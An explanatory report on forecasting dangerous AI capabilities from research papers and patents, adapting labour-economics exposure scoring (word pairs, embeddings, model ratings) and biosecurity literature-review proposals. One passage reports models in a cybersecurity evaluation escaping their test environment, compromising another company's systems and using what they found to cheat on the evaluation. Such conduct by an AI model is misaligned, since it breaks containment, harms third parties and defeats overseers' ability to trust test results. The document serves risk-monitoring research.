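# Forecasting hazardous AI capabilities from research papers and patents

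## What forecasting a dangerous capability from text involves

Forecasting hazardous AI capabilities from research papers and patents is a proposed early-warning method. A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI system that would materially help someone cause serious harm, or would let the system cause it. The method would compare new papers and patents with descriptions of dangerous activities and raise an alarm when one closely matches. Labour economists already make a similar comparison to estimate which jobs a technology will affect.

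Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, estimated how exposed occupations are to AI by comparing descriptions of their tasks with 24,758 AI patents. They took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured how alike the lists were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For example, cardiovascular technologists, who run heart-imaging equipment, watch gauges and video screens during the imaging. That task scored 0.8753 against a US patent for software that analyses coronary angiograms, which are X-ray images of the heart's arteries. The researchers marked a task as exposed if its best patent match put it in the top tenth of all tasks. They marked 16 of the technologists' 25 tasks as exposed, including this one,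 which gave the occupation an exposure score of 0.64, the highest of any.

The arithmetic stays the same if the technologist's duty is replaced with a step in a dangerous activity, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) built an earlier version of the method around pairs of words like "diagnose disease" and meant it for "arbitrary technologies and economic domains". Webb also stressed that the score measures exposure to a technology, not its adoption. That makes it a leading indicator, which a warning system needs. An economist can use the score to publish an undated ranking of occupations, but a warning has to identify a particular ability and arrive in time for someone to act on it.

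### The texts on each side of the comparison

A preprint is a research paper posted online before peer review. Preprints are dated, and their titles and abstracts are free to read in bulk, so automated monitoring usually starts there. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened biology preprints for worrying content using only titles and abstracts, but they acknowledge that methods sections, supplements and code typically hold the specifics that matter most. Early papers may also lack the words that a later reader would search for. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) found that in July 2011 PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, held eight records on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, all of which used a laboratory code name.

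An inventor or company applies for a patent at a patent office, which publishes most applications about 18 months after the first filing and later grants the patent if the invention qualifies. *A Survey on Patent Analysis* (2024) notes that the whole process often takes considerable time. The document has a title, an abstract that summarises the invention, a longer description, and numbered claims that define what the owner may stop others from doing. Webb matched only on titles, because a title tends to name the invention's main use while the abstract and claims tend to be full of technical detail. Septiandri and colleagues also used abstracts, which they considered more likely to mention a field of application. They worked from granted patents, which are suitable for studying the past, but waiting for the grant would delay a forecast by the time between publication and grant.

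Because filing a patent costs money, Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* describes patents as "predictions of future commercial relevance". Patents are therefore a doubtful guide to activities that have no lawful market. Even for ordinary work, they are only loosely tied to what companies build. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), the preprint version of the heart-scan study, acknowledges that a company may patent a system to block rivals and never build it, or build one and keep it secret. It suggests adding research papers and code repositories to the patents.

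The other side of the comparison is the task description, a short text saying what someone does. Many such descriptions are available for jobs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in the current O*NET. It also warns that a task may sound suitable for AI but still depend in practice on physical access or exact execution.

O*NET has no entries for attacks, so descriptions of dangerous activities must come from other sources. One source for computer security is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that intruders use against organisations' networks. MITRE, a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK and a companion catalogue, ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) explains how testers combine the two. Google DeepMind's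 *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) sorts the results of AI tests by the phase of an attack they would help. For biology, Sharma and colleagues took their criteria from the US government's 2024 policy on risky life-science research and from an international export-control list.

AI developers and governments describe capabilities more broadly. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator expects extra precautions. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, gives the example of a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes its list from a since-revoked US executive order, which includes substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire weapons of mass destruction.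 Both describe outcomes rather than pieces of work like those in O*NET. Somebody would have to write the steps in between, and their choice of steps would determine what is being forecast.

In biology, whether a capability counts as having arrived can depend on whether the task is described as writing a protocol or doing the laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work itself. Musheno's own test is whether an ability materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm for a specified actor, which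 an impressive skill may not do.

### Five events that "before deployment" runs together

Between the first paper on an idea and the first harm, five different things can happen:

- **Publication.** Someone describes an idea or technique that could lead to the ability.
- **Demonstration.** Someone shows an AI system doing the task, perhaps a research prototype in expert hands.
- **Internal possession.** A model inside a developer can do the task, whether or not anyone there has checked.
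- **Deployment.** The developer makes the model available to users, inside the company or to the public.
- **Misuse.** Someone uses the ability to cause harm.

Events do not have to follow the order of the list, and publication and demonstration can come in the same document. According to CSIS, researchers reported in 2026 that they had used AI models to write thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A monitor that flagged their paper would have correctly identified the ability, but only after it had been demonstrated.

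Internal possession of a capability is harder to date than the rest. *The Singapore Consensus* observes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after developers have built and deployed a system, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes the same point about dangerous ones. The recorded date is therefore when somebody noticed the capability. The system may have had it earlier, so a forecast can look more timely than it was.

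Deployment also has more than one date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, an early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. The card is dated April 7. A text monitor that raised an alarm about the model's abilities on March 10 would have done so four weeks before the public document appeared, but two weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. Anthropic later developed a separate line of models to offer abilities of this level more widely because, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, general availability "comes with risks" of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

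A model can also cause harm before its release, without any customer misusing it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

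A forecast "before deployment" should therefore precede capability arrival, the first date on which some AI system can do the task to a stated standard, whether or not anyone has released it. An alarm between arrival and public release still literally comes before deployment, and it could help a government or an outside researcher who has no access to the model. It adds little for the developer, who can test the model directly.

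### How to score a forecast

In this example, a method flags some of 1,000 task descriptions, predicting that AI will be able to do those tasks within two years. After two years, we count how many of the flagged and unflagged tasks AI can do. The numbers below are invented.

| | Capability arrived | No capability arrived | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
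| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 flagged tasks for which no capability arrived are false alarms, and the five arrivals without a flag are misses. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 64, or 23%. Recall is the share of arrivals that the method flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of tasks without an arrival that the method flagged, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

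In the example, more than three in four alarms are false despite a false positive rate of only 5%, because the base rate, the share of all tasks for which a capability actually arrives, is only 2%. If capabilities had arrived for 200 of the 1,000 tasks instead of 20, the same method with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 79%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. In one forecast of growing research topics that Gracia reviews, precision was 27% and recall 63% against a base rate of 13.5%, so an alarm was right about twice as often as a random pick.

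The pool from which the random picks come matters as well. Gracia's own detector, run on past biomedical literature, filled 120 places with topics that it expected to take off, and 85 did: their yearly volume of papers at least tripled within three years and reached 100. Random draws from all the topics in the corpus would have produced 1.8 successes. Random draws from the detector's own shortlist of candidates would have produced 26.7. The detector beats chance about 47-fold by one standard and about threefold by the other, and Gracia rightly judges it by the harder one. (Gracia also developed it with the past outcomes known; the lists that will test it on the future come due in 2029 and 2030.)

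Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the event it warns of, and both can be dated in more than one way. Gracia's detector places the rise of sofosbuvir in July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved the drug, but other reasonable ways of dating the rise shorten the lead to as little as seven months. Gracia also says that the case was picked because it is famous.

Even if papers and patents precede dangerous capabilities by a long time on average, they may give no warning in an important case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this problem in model testing, where evaluators look for milder "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. The gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the dangerous ability may appear with no precursor at all. Forecasts from papers and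 patents can fail in the same two ways. A monthly scan can come too late if a capability appears two weeks after publication, and no scan can detect unpublished work.

### No one has tested the whole method

A full test would fix a set of dangerous task descriptions, score them against the papers and patents available at a series of past dates, and compare the dates of any resulting alarms with the dates when AI systems became able to do the tasks. Repeated searches of preprint servers and the open web, up to early December 2026, found no published study that does this. The evidence therefore has to come from related work that covers parts of such a test.

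Among studies of hazards, the one by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to this kind of forecasting. They filtered 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 by keyword, which left 2,361, and had the language model GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. It gave 232 papers an average of 3 or more on at least one criterion. Over three repeat runs, none of the 17 criteria reached the usual standard for reliable scoring. More important for forecasting, a high score means only that a paper's title and abstract touch on a sensitive subject. The study does not measure what a person or an AI system could do with the paper, and it has no later outcomes to check the scores against.

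Other studies check their results against later outcomes, but not against the arrival of a capability. Septiandri and colleagues applied their measure to patents for robots and software and compared the results with US census data from 1980 to 2010. They associate exposure to robots with a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages. Gracia uses growth in the number of papers as the outcome, as does *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI research itself. *BackTrend* gave AI systems the name of a topic that had matured by 2024, such as large language models, and asked them to identify the obscure research directions that had contributed to it, using only evidence from before 2024. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, even though it was given the name of the mature topic, which a forecaster watching for a new danger would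 not have.

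## How patents and papers are matched to tasks

Labour economists have compared patents with job tasks in three main ways. Webb counted the word pairs that a patent and a task share. Later researchers averaged the embeddings of single words, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, while Septiandri and colleagues computed one embedding for each whole text. Other researchers don't use patents and instead ask people or language models to judge how much AI would speed up each task. All of these methods produce an exposure score for a task or an occupation.

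### Counting pairs of words

Webb starts with a set of patents for one technology. For AI, he finds them by searching for terms such as "neural network", according to *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). A program then picks out the verbs in each patent title and the nouns they act on. A title such as "Method for diagnosing disease" yields the pair (diagnose, disease). Brookings reports 8,000 pairs from 16,400 AI patents. The program extracts pairs from job tasks in the same way. A doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition yields (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition).

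The pairs (diagnose, disease) and (diagnose, condition) do not match word for word. Webb reduces this problem by replacing nouns with broader categories from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning, so that related nouns can count as the same object.

The next step is to count how common each pair is among all the pairs from the technology's patents. If 20 of 10,000 pairs were (diagnose, condition), its frequency would be 0.002. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average frequency of the pairs in its tasks:

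$$\text{Exposure}=\frac{\sum_k w_k \sum_{c\in S_k} f_c}{\sum_k w_k\,|S_k|}$$

The index $k$ runs over the occupation's tasks, $S_k$ is the set of pairs in task $k$, $|S_k|$ is the number of those pairs, and $f_c$ is the frequency of pair $c$ in the patents. The weight $w_k$ comes from O*NET's ratings of how important the task is to the occupation. If a doctor had only the one task above, and (interpret, test) never appeared in an AI patent, the score would be (0 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.001.

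To score a different technology, Webb only has to swap the patents and recount. Anyone can check why a task scored as it did by looking at its pairs, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rate the method as much less of a "black box" than later ones. But a pair keeps very little of the original sentence. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of a farming task, "Document and maintain records of precision agriculture information". The method reduced it to (maintain, record) and scored it zero, although an AI patent covered classifying soil and crop measurements for farmers.

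### Averaging the embeddings of words

Patents are hard to match to job descriptions because the two use different vocabularies. *Measuring Document Similarity With Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings* (Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt, 2022) illustrates the problem with two documents, one containing "dog" and "cat" and the other "puppy" and "kitten". If each document becomes a list of ones and zeros marking which of the four words it contains, the lists are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their similarity is zero because the documents share no words.

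Word embeddings avoid this problem by placing related words close together. Seegmiller and colleagues use GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings that represents each word with 300 numbers. Its makers counted how often words occur within ten words of each other in a very large body of text, giving nearer words more weight. They then adjusted the numbers until the embeddings of any two words, multiplied together, came as close as possible to the logarithm of that count, after correcting for how common each word is. "Dog" and "puppy" tend to appear near the same words, so their embeddings are similar.

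To represent a document, Seegmiller and colleagues keep its nouns and verbs and take a weighted average of their embeddings:

$$X_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k,\qquad w_{ik}=\frac{c_{ik}}{\sum_j c_{ij}}\times\log\frac{N}{n_k}$$

$X_i$ is the embedding of document $i$ and $x_k$ is the embedding of word $k$. The fraction is the word's share of the document, where $c_{ik}$ is the number of times the word occurs there. In the logarithm, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_k$ is the number that contain the word. The product of the fraction and the logarithm, known as TF-IDF, is large for words that occur often in the document but appear in few other documents.

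Without the weights, the average would mostly reflect words that most patents contain. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patents include "invention" and 10 include "angiogram". The logarithm is about 0.1 for "invention" and 4.6 for "angiogram", so if a patent uses each word once, "angiogram" gets about 44 times the weight. The researchers suggest counting $N$ and $n_k$ separately for patents and for job descriptions, because "invention" is boilerplate in a patent but might be informative in a job description.

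They then compare a patent with an occupation by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(X_i,X_j)=\frac{X_i\cdot X_j}{\lVert X_i\rVert\,\lVert X_j\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction matters. By this measure, an 1883 patent for a knitting machine was closest to the operators of textile knitting and weaving machines, followed by sewing-machine operators and people who sew by hand. For railroad conductors, the closest patent was one for automatic train control.

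Almost every pair of documents gets a positive score, even unrelated ones, so Seegmiller and colleagues rely mainly on the order of the scores. In one application, they set every score below the 80th percentile to 0 and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. They also describe subtracting each year's average score to correct for old patents, whose poorly scanned text lowers their similarity to everything. Preprints have cleaner text, but their vocabulary changes over time, so a monitor that ran for years would need a similar correction.

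The average ignores word order. Septiandri and colleagues point out that this makes "data entry and analysis" and "analysis of entry data" appear similar, although they are different tasks. According to *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021), matching patents to an occupation's full description tends to find patents about its general setting, such as hair-care products, and miss patents for the individual tasks its workers do. That paper matches each task separately, as Septiandri and colleagues later did.

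### Embedding whole texts

Newer language models can turn a sentence or paragraph into a single embedding that accounts for word order and context. In 2022, Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that comparing about 10 million patents with 700 occupations would take several months with a context-sensitive model, rather than the minutes needed with averaged word embeddings. Septiandri and colleagues worked on a smaller scale. They started with 74,875 patents that an official classification marked as related to AI and kept the 24,758 in its class of core AI applications. Pairing these with 17,879 O*NET tasks from 759 occupations gives about 443 million comparisons.

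They used a model called Sentence-T5, whose developers had trained it on two billion pairs of questions and answers and then on pairs of sentences that people had checked for meaning. They embedded each task description and each patent's title and abstract. The AI Impact measure then takes, for each task $t$, the similarity of the closest patent $p$:

$$\alpha_t=\max_p \ \text{sim}(v_t,v_p)$$

Here $v_t$ and $v_p$ are the embeddings of the task and the patent. The researchers chose the maximum because in an average over all the patents, thousands of irrelevant inventions would outweigh one relevant one. They also tried splitting abstracts into sentences and taking the best match, but the whole abstract scored higher in 99 of 100 test cases.

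Every task has a closest patent, even if that patent is unrelated to it, which is why the measure has its cut-off at the top tenth of tasks. With $p_{90}(\alpha)$ for that 90th percentile, the score of occupation $j$ is:

$$x_j=\frac{\text{number of tasks in } j \text{ with } \alpha_t>p_{90}(\alpha)}{\text{number of tasks in } j}$$

Each task counts equally, regardless of its importance to the job. The researchers rejected a cut-off at the 95th percentile because it would have left 55% of occupations with no exposed tasks.

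The raw similarities are hard to interpret because they lie so close together. Septiandri and colleagues list the best match for each of the 20 most exposed occupations, and all score between 0.82 and 0.89. The farming task that scored zero on word pairs reaches 0.79. A similarity of 0.79 therefore does not mean a patent covers 79% of a task, and a small shift in the cut-off can change which tasks count as exposed.

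### A worked example

Suppose a librarian has three tasks: writing catalogue entries for new books, reordering lost books, and reading stories to children. There are two patents, one for software that assigns subject headings to documents and one for a stock-control system that reorders missing items. The embeddings below are invented and have three numbers each. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of which has meaning on its own.

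| Task | Embedding | Similarity to subject-heading patent (2, 1, 2) | Similarity to stock-control patent (0, 3, 4) | Highest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Write catalogue entries | (6, 2, 3) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Reorder lost books | (2, 6, 3) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Read stories to children | (3, 4, 0) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

For the catalogue-entry task and the subject-heading patent, the numerator of the cosine formula is 6×2 + 2×1 + 3×2 = 20. The task's embedding has length √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7, and the patent's has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The similarity is 20 / (7×3) ≈ 0.95.

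The cut-off comes from the tasks of all occupations, so the librarian's three tasks alone cannot determine it. If it were 0.90, only the catalogue entries would pass, and the librarian's score would be 0.33. If it were 0.85, reordering would also pass, and the score would double to 0.67.

Using the maximum also affects the ranking. The catalogue entries have the closest single match, but averaged over the two patents, they score 0.73 and reordering scores 0.81.

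A different way to combine the similarities is to count how many patents are close to a task. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, do this for almost two centuries of US patents. Their group includes all three authors of the averaged-embedding method, but they now embed whole texts. They treat a patent and a task as linked if their similarity is above the 95th percentile of patent–task pairs, and they define the task's exposure as the share of the period's patents that are linked to it:

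$$\text{Exposure}_t=\frac{\text{number of patents with } \text{sim}(v_t,v_p)>p_{95}}{\text{number of patents}}$$

If this cut-off on pairs is 0.70 in the librarian's case, both patents count as close to reordering, so reordering scores 1. The catalogue entries score 0.5 and the stories score 0. Reordering is the most exposed task by this measure, whereas the AI Impact measure ranks the catalogue entries first.

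The maximum is attractive for early warning because a single new document can raise it at once. A task's share is steadier. With 10,000 patents in the period, one new patent would move it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But the share also stays flat if patenting doubles in every field at once, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it measures the direction of innovation and not its intensity.

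They summarise an occupation with two numbers, the mean exposure of its tasks and the variance around that mean, which they call concentration. For the librarian, the mean is 0.5 and the concentration is 0.17. Both numbers matter in their economic model because, if a technology takes over only a few tasks, workers can move their time to the rest, and demand for the occupation may even grow.

### Rating tasks without patents

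Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, left out documents about the technology and wrote a rubric. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Raters choose between three main labels:

- **E0:** no such saving, or worse output.
- **E1:** the language model alone is enough.
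- **E2:** the model alone is not enough, but software that someone could build on top of it would be.

The full rubric has a separate label, E3, for tasks that need image capabilities, which the researchers merge with E2 in their analysis. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 both applied the rubric to O*NET. Eloundou and colleagues then computed three scores for each occupation from the shares of its tasks with each label:

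$$\alpha=E1,\qquad \beta=E1+0.5\,E2,\qquad \zeta=E1+E2$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha_t$ of the AI Impact measure.) Tasks that O*NET lists as core to an occupation get twice the weight of supplemental ones.

Suppose raters label the librarian's catalogue entries E1, the reordering E2 because it needs a connection to the library's records, and the stories E0. With equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0.33, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\zeta$ is 0.67. If only the catalogue entries are core, $\beta$ rises to 0.63. The credit for unbuilt software also makes a large difference in the real data. Based on human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 on $\alpha$ and 0.46 on $\zeta$.

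*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) calls such measures "blackbox" because the rater supplies a label without showing how the rubric led to it. The labels also depend on the rubric's wording. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 two versions of the rubric, its labels agreed in 76% of cases on the measure behind $\beta$. A greater drawback for forecasting is that the rubric describes AI at a particular moment. Eloundou and colleagues say they measure what was feasible when they wrote and make no prediction about timing. Other researchers still reuse the 2023 scores, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticizes the fact that the original paper's warnings about their limits are sometimes left out.

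Two papers from 2026 try to update the ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* keeps the four labels but rewrites their definitions for AI agents. *Who Counts as Exposed?* builds on that work and assumes a worker has a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and operate office software but cannot access a company's internal systems. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each rate every task. They must split the task into two to five parts and label it according to the part that takes the most time, so that a minor step AI can speed up does not decide the result.

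The raters also receive up to five passages from a collection of about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts. The pipeline finds the 40 passages whose embeddings are closest to the task, rescores them with slower, more exact methods, and drops those below a relevance threshold, which may leave a task with none. The abstracts are mostly about AI and work, not technical papers on new AI systems, and the researchers do not treat any passage as proof that AI can do a task. A hazard monitor could still use the same approach, with embeddings narrowing thousands of papers down to a handful and a language model judging whether any of them shows the ability in question.

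*Who Counts as Exposed?* weights each task in the final occupation score by its estimated share of working time. If the librarian spent 80% of the day reading stories and 10% on each of the other tasks, $\beta$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.15. The index has two versions, one of which is adjusted to match records of what people use Claude for. Exposure scores made from usage records alone would be of little help to a warning system. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one such score, in which a task scores zero until it accounts for about 100 queries to Claude, which cannot happen before deployment.

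Text similarity and model ratings agree only loosely. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) scored the same tasks both ways. For the similarity score, it compared each task with 680 descriptions of real AI use and kept the closest match. The correlation between this score and the models' ratings was 0.28 for single tasks, so each accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The comparison used no patents, but it suggests that a hazard monitor's alarms would depend heavily on which method it used.

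### What must change for preprints and dangerous tasks

The formulas work for any collection of documents. *Follow the money* (2024), for example, matches O*NET occupations with descriptions of AI start-ups. Preprints would need their own word weights if the monitor averaged word embeddings, because phrases like "we propose" are as common in abstracts as "invention" is in patents. Abstracts may also describe a method and its test results in more detail than its possible uses. Liu and colleagues dealt with uneven patent texts by having a language model write a short description of each patent's key innovation, and a monitor could do the same for papers.

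Forecasters cannot use every filter that economists use. For example, one study described by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues keeps only "breakthrough" patents, meaning novel ones that later patents cite often. A forecaster cannot apply this filter to newly published papers because nobody has cited them yet.

The task list should describe dangerous steps about as briefly and specifically as O*NET describes job tasks. A language model could draft it. Liu and colleagues used one with web search to write about fourteen tasks for each US census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, 84,393 entries in total. They compared a sample of decades with official job descriptions and found the two fairly similar. The 2010 entries were so close to O*NET that they suspect the model had found O*NET online. Experts would have to check the list of dangerous activities.

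A monitor that relied on ratings would also need a new question. Halving a worker's time is a sensible test for a job, but for a hazard it matters more whether someone who would otherwise fail at the step could now complete it.

A percentile cut-off for similarity needs a large population of tasks, but a dangerous activity may have only a dozen steps. A top-10% cut-off would then select about one step, regardless of what AI can do. One solution is to calculate the cut-off from thousands of ordinary O*NET tasks and see which dangerous steps exceed it. Another is to find past papers that led to a capability and set a fixed similarity threshold that would have included them.

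The cut-off must also use only information available on the date of the forecast. Liu and colleagues calculate theirs from patents issued within twenty years either side of the start of each decade, so the cut-off for 1940 depends on patents from 1959. That is fine for a history of technology, but it would invalidate a backtest, which runs a forecasting method using only the data available at some past date and compares its output with what happened next.

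Time affects the similarity itself too. A monitor would recalculate each step's best match as papers arrive:

$$\alpha_t(T)=\max_{p \text{ published by } T}\ \text{sim}(v_t,v_p)$$

The alarm date is the first $T$ at which this value passes the cut-off. The value is a maximum over a growing collection, so it can never fall. Even without progress in AI, more papers would mean more chances of a close match, so a cut-off that suits 10,000 papers may be too low for a million.

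Scoring a job by the share of its tasks that are exposed makes sense, since a tool that handles 16 of a technologist's 25 tasks changes the work a good deal. This method works less well for an attack, which usually depends on all of its steps. Economists make a similar assumption about production in some of their models, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrate with a car factory, where welding the chassis is no substitute for installing the brakes. If AI can help with nine of an attack's ten steps, a score of 0.9 could overstate the danger, because the remaining step may be the one that has always stopped people.

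The reverse case is more worrying. If an attacker can already manage nine steps and AI supplies the tenth, the exposed share is only 0.1. In Liu and colleagues' model, concentrated exposure is less of a concern because workers can turn to their other tasks. For a hazard, exposure concentrated on the hardest step could account for all of the danger.

A more suitable score would therefore be the lowest value of $\alpha_t$ among the steps that the actor cannot already do. It would pass the cut-off only when every remaining obstacle had a close match in the literature. Because that could make the warning late, the monitor could also raise a separate alarm for each obstacle. Either way, someone must first decide which steps are obstacles for a given actor, since a trained virologist and a beginner would need different lists.

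## The case for watching papers and patents

Anyone can read papers and patents, whereas testing an AI model requires access to the model and a safe way to run the test. Papers and patents also cover developers who would never agree to a test, and they often appear before any product does. A program can read new ones as fast as they come out.

Webb made the economic version of this argument. Economists usually learn how a technology affected jobs from employment records, which are available only after the effects have occurred. Webb's measure uses only patents and task descriptions, so it also works for technologies that haven't affected jobs yet. Webb first measured how exposed occupations were to robots and software, which had been spreading through workplaces for decades, and found that employment and wages had fallen in the most exposed occupations. Webb then measured exposure to AI in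 the same way, before comparable data on its effects existed.

Waiting for a record of a dangerous capability's effects could mean waiting for attacks. But Webb had some reason to trust the AI scores because the method had already worked on two earlier technologies, while a hazard monitor has not been tested this way.

### Why read about biological tools instead of testing them

Biosecurity researchers have made the most detailed case for monitoring the literature. They are mainly concerned with biological AI tools, specialised models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a mutation will change a virus.

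In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead explains why these tools are harder to test than chatbots. Red-teamers, who try to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, mostly want to know whether it can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, and an expert can check its answers. A tool that designs viruses could produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before. To find out whether a design works, testers might have to make the virus and measure its virulence. Halstead thinks this would likely be "both too dangerous and too costly".

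This objection applies mainly to tools that design things. Testers can check a predictive tool against existing measurements. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran's review of AI in biology, describes one such test, EVEREST, a benchmark for predicting the effects of viral mutations. Testers can also try some design tools on a harmless stand-in, as researchers did when they used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. But that doesn't show whether the tool would work for a virus that infects people.

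Regulators can roughly estimate a chatbot's abilities from the computing power used to train it, but Halstead doubts that this works for biological tools. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Halstead knew of at most three that met this threshold. Smaller tools can also be better at a particular job. On EVEREST, models built specifically for work on viruses generally beat larger ones such as Evo 2, a model for biology in general. The researchers had not fine-tuned the larger models on viral data, so the gap might shrink. If computing power doesn't identify the risky tools, someone has to find out what each tool does, and the quickest way is to read about it.

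The number of developers is another reason to read papers and patents. A government can talk to the handful of companies that make the leading chatbots, but many research groups in many countries make biological tools, often cheaply. Most of these groups follow the norms of open science, publishing their methods and letting anyone download their tools, so a monitor can follow their work by reading.

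An openly released tool is easy to find but hard to control, because users can strip the safeguards from copies they have downloaded and the developer can't take those copies back. An alarm on the day of release comes too late to prevent it, but could still prompt other defences. Of these, Halstead prefers requiring DNA synthesis companies to check every order for dangerous sequences.

Coverage is also getting worse in one respect. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the companies Isomorphic Labs and Nabla give outsiders no access to their latest models. Isomorphic has announced large gains in its drug-design system and attributes them to unpublished data and methods. A monitor would see the announcement but learn little about how the system works. NTI acknowledges that closed access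 may prevent some misuse while making it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

Even so, publication can give useful notice. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to. According to Teran, six months after AlphaFold 3 came out, other developers released Boltz-1, an open-source competitor with comparable abilities that took a quarter of the computing power to train. Anyone who had read about AlphaFold 3 had half a year to prepare for the ability to become freely available. This is a single case involving a tool with mostly beneficial uses, and the warning was of a capability's spread rather than its first appearance.

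A record of which published tools are dangerous could also help governments anticipate what novices would gain if AI agents became able to run those tools reliably. Halstead says novices are unlikely to use the tools successfully because they lack the biology and programming skills. A general-purpose AI system could eventually make up for this by choosing the tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language. NTI reports that coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have already made the tools' code more accessible.

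Halstead therefore recommends that governments review the literature repeatedly. They would first list the dangerous abilities a biological tool might have and estimate the risk each would create. Reviewers would then look through papers from industry and universities for evidence that released tools have those abilities. A government could respond to the findings by ordering closer tests, funding work on safeguards, issuing guidance or writing new rules. The review would not create new dangerous knowledge, but Halstead would keep the results private because a list of the most dangerous tools would attract people who might misuse them.

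Smith, Rose and colleagues make much the same recommendation in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. They say that evaluations are not "currently a practical method" for assessing the risk from these tools. They ask the UK government to consult experts and run regular structured reviews of journals and of professional and informally published reports. They think the risks are still too poorly understood for anyone to design good regulation, and that the reviews would help people understand them better.

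Estimating the risks in advance also helps with a problem in testing. Several experts told NTI that the field has often measured what models can do without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without that decision, there is no agreed response to a test result. A warning from papers or patents would have the same problem unless someone had already decided which abilities would require a response.

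Both recommendations call for cataloguing abilities that tools already have. Reviewers would mostly find a capability after someone had demonstrated it, and often after its release, but they hope to find it before anyone misuses it.

### Catalogues of tools that already exist

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience carried out a review of this kind, the Global Risk Index, in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The team divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, then collected 1,131 tools from 76 countries. A literature search supplied 890, experts suggested 196, and a further targeted search added 45.

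These three numbers add up to the total of unique tools, so the literature search found at least 79% of the tools the team knew about. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate the search. Its share of all existing tools is unknown, because nobody can count the tools that all three searches missed.

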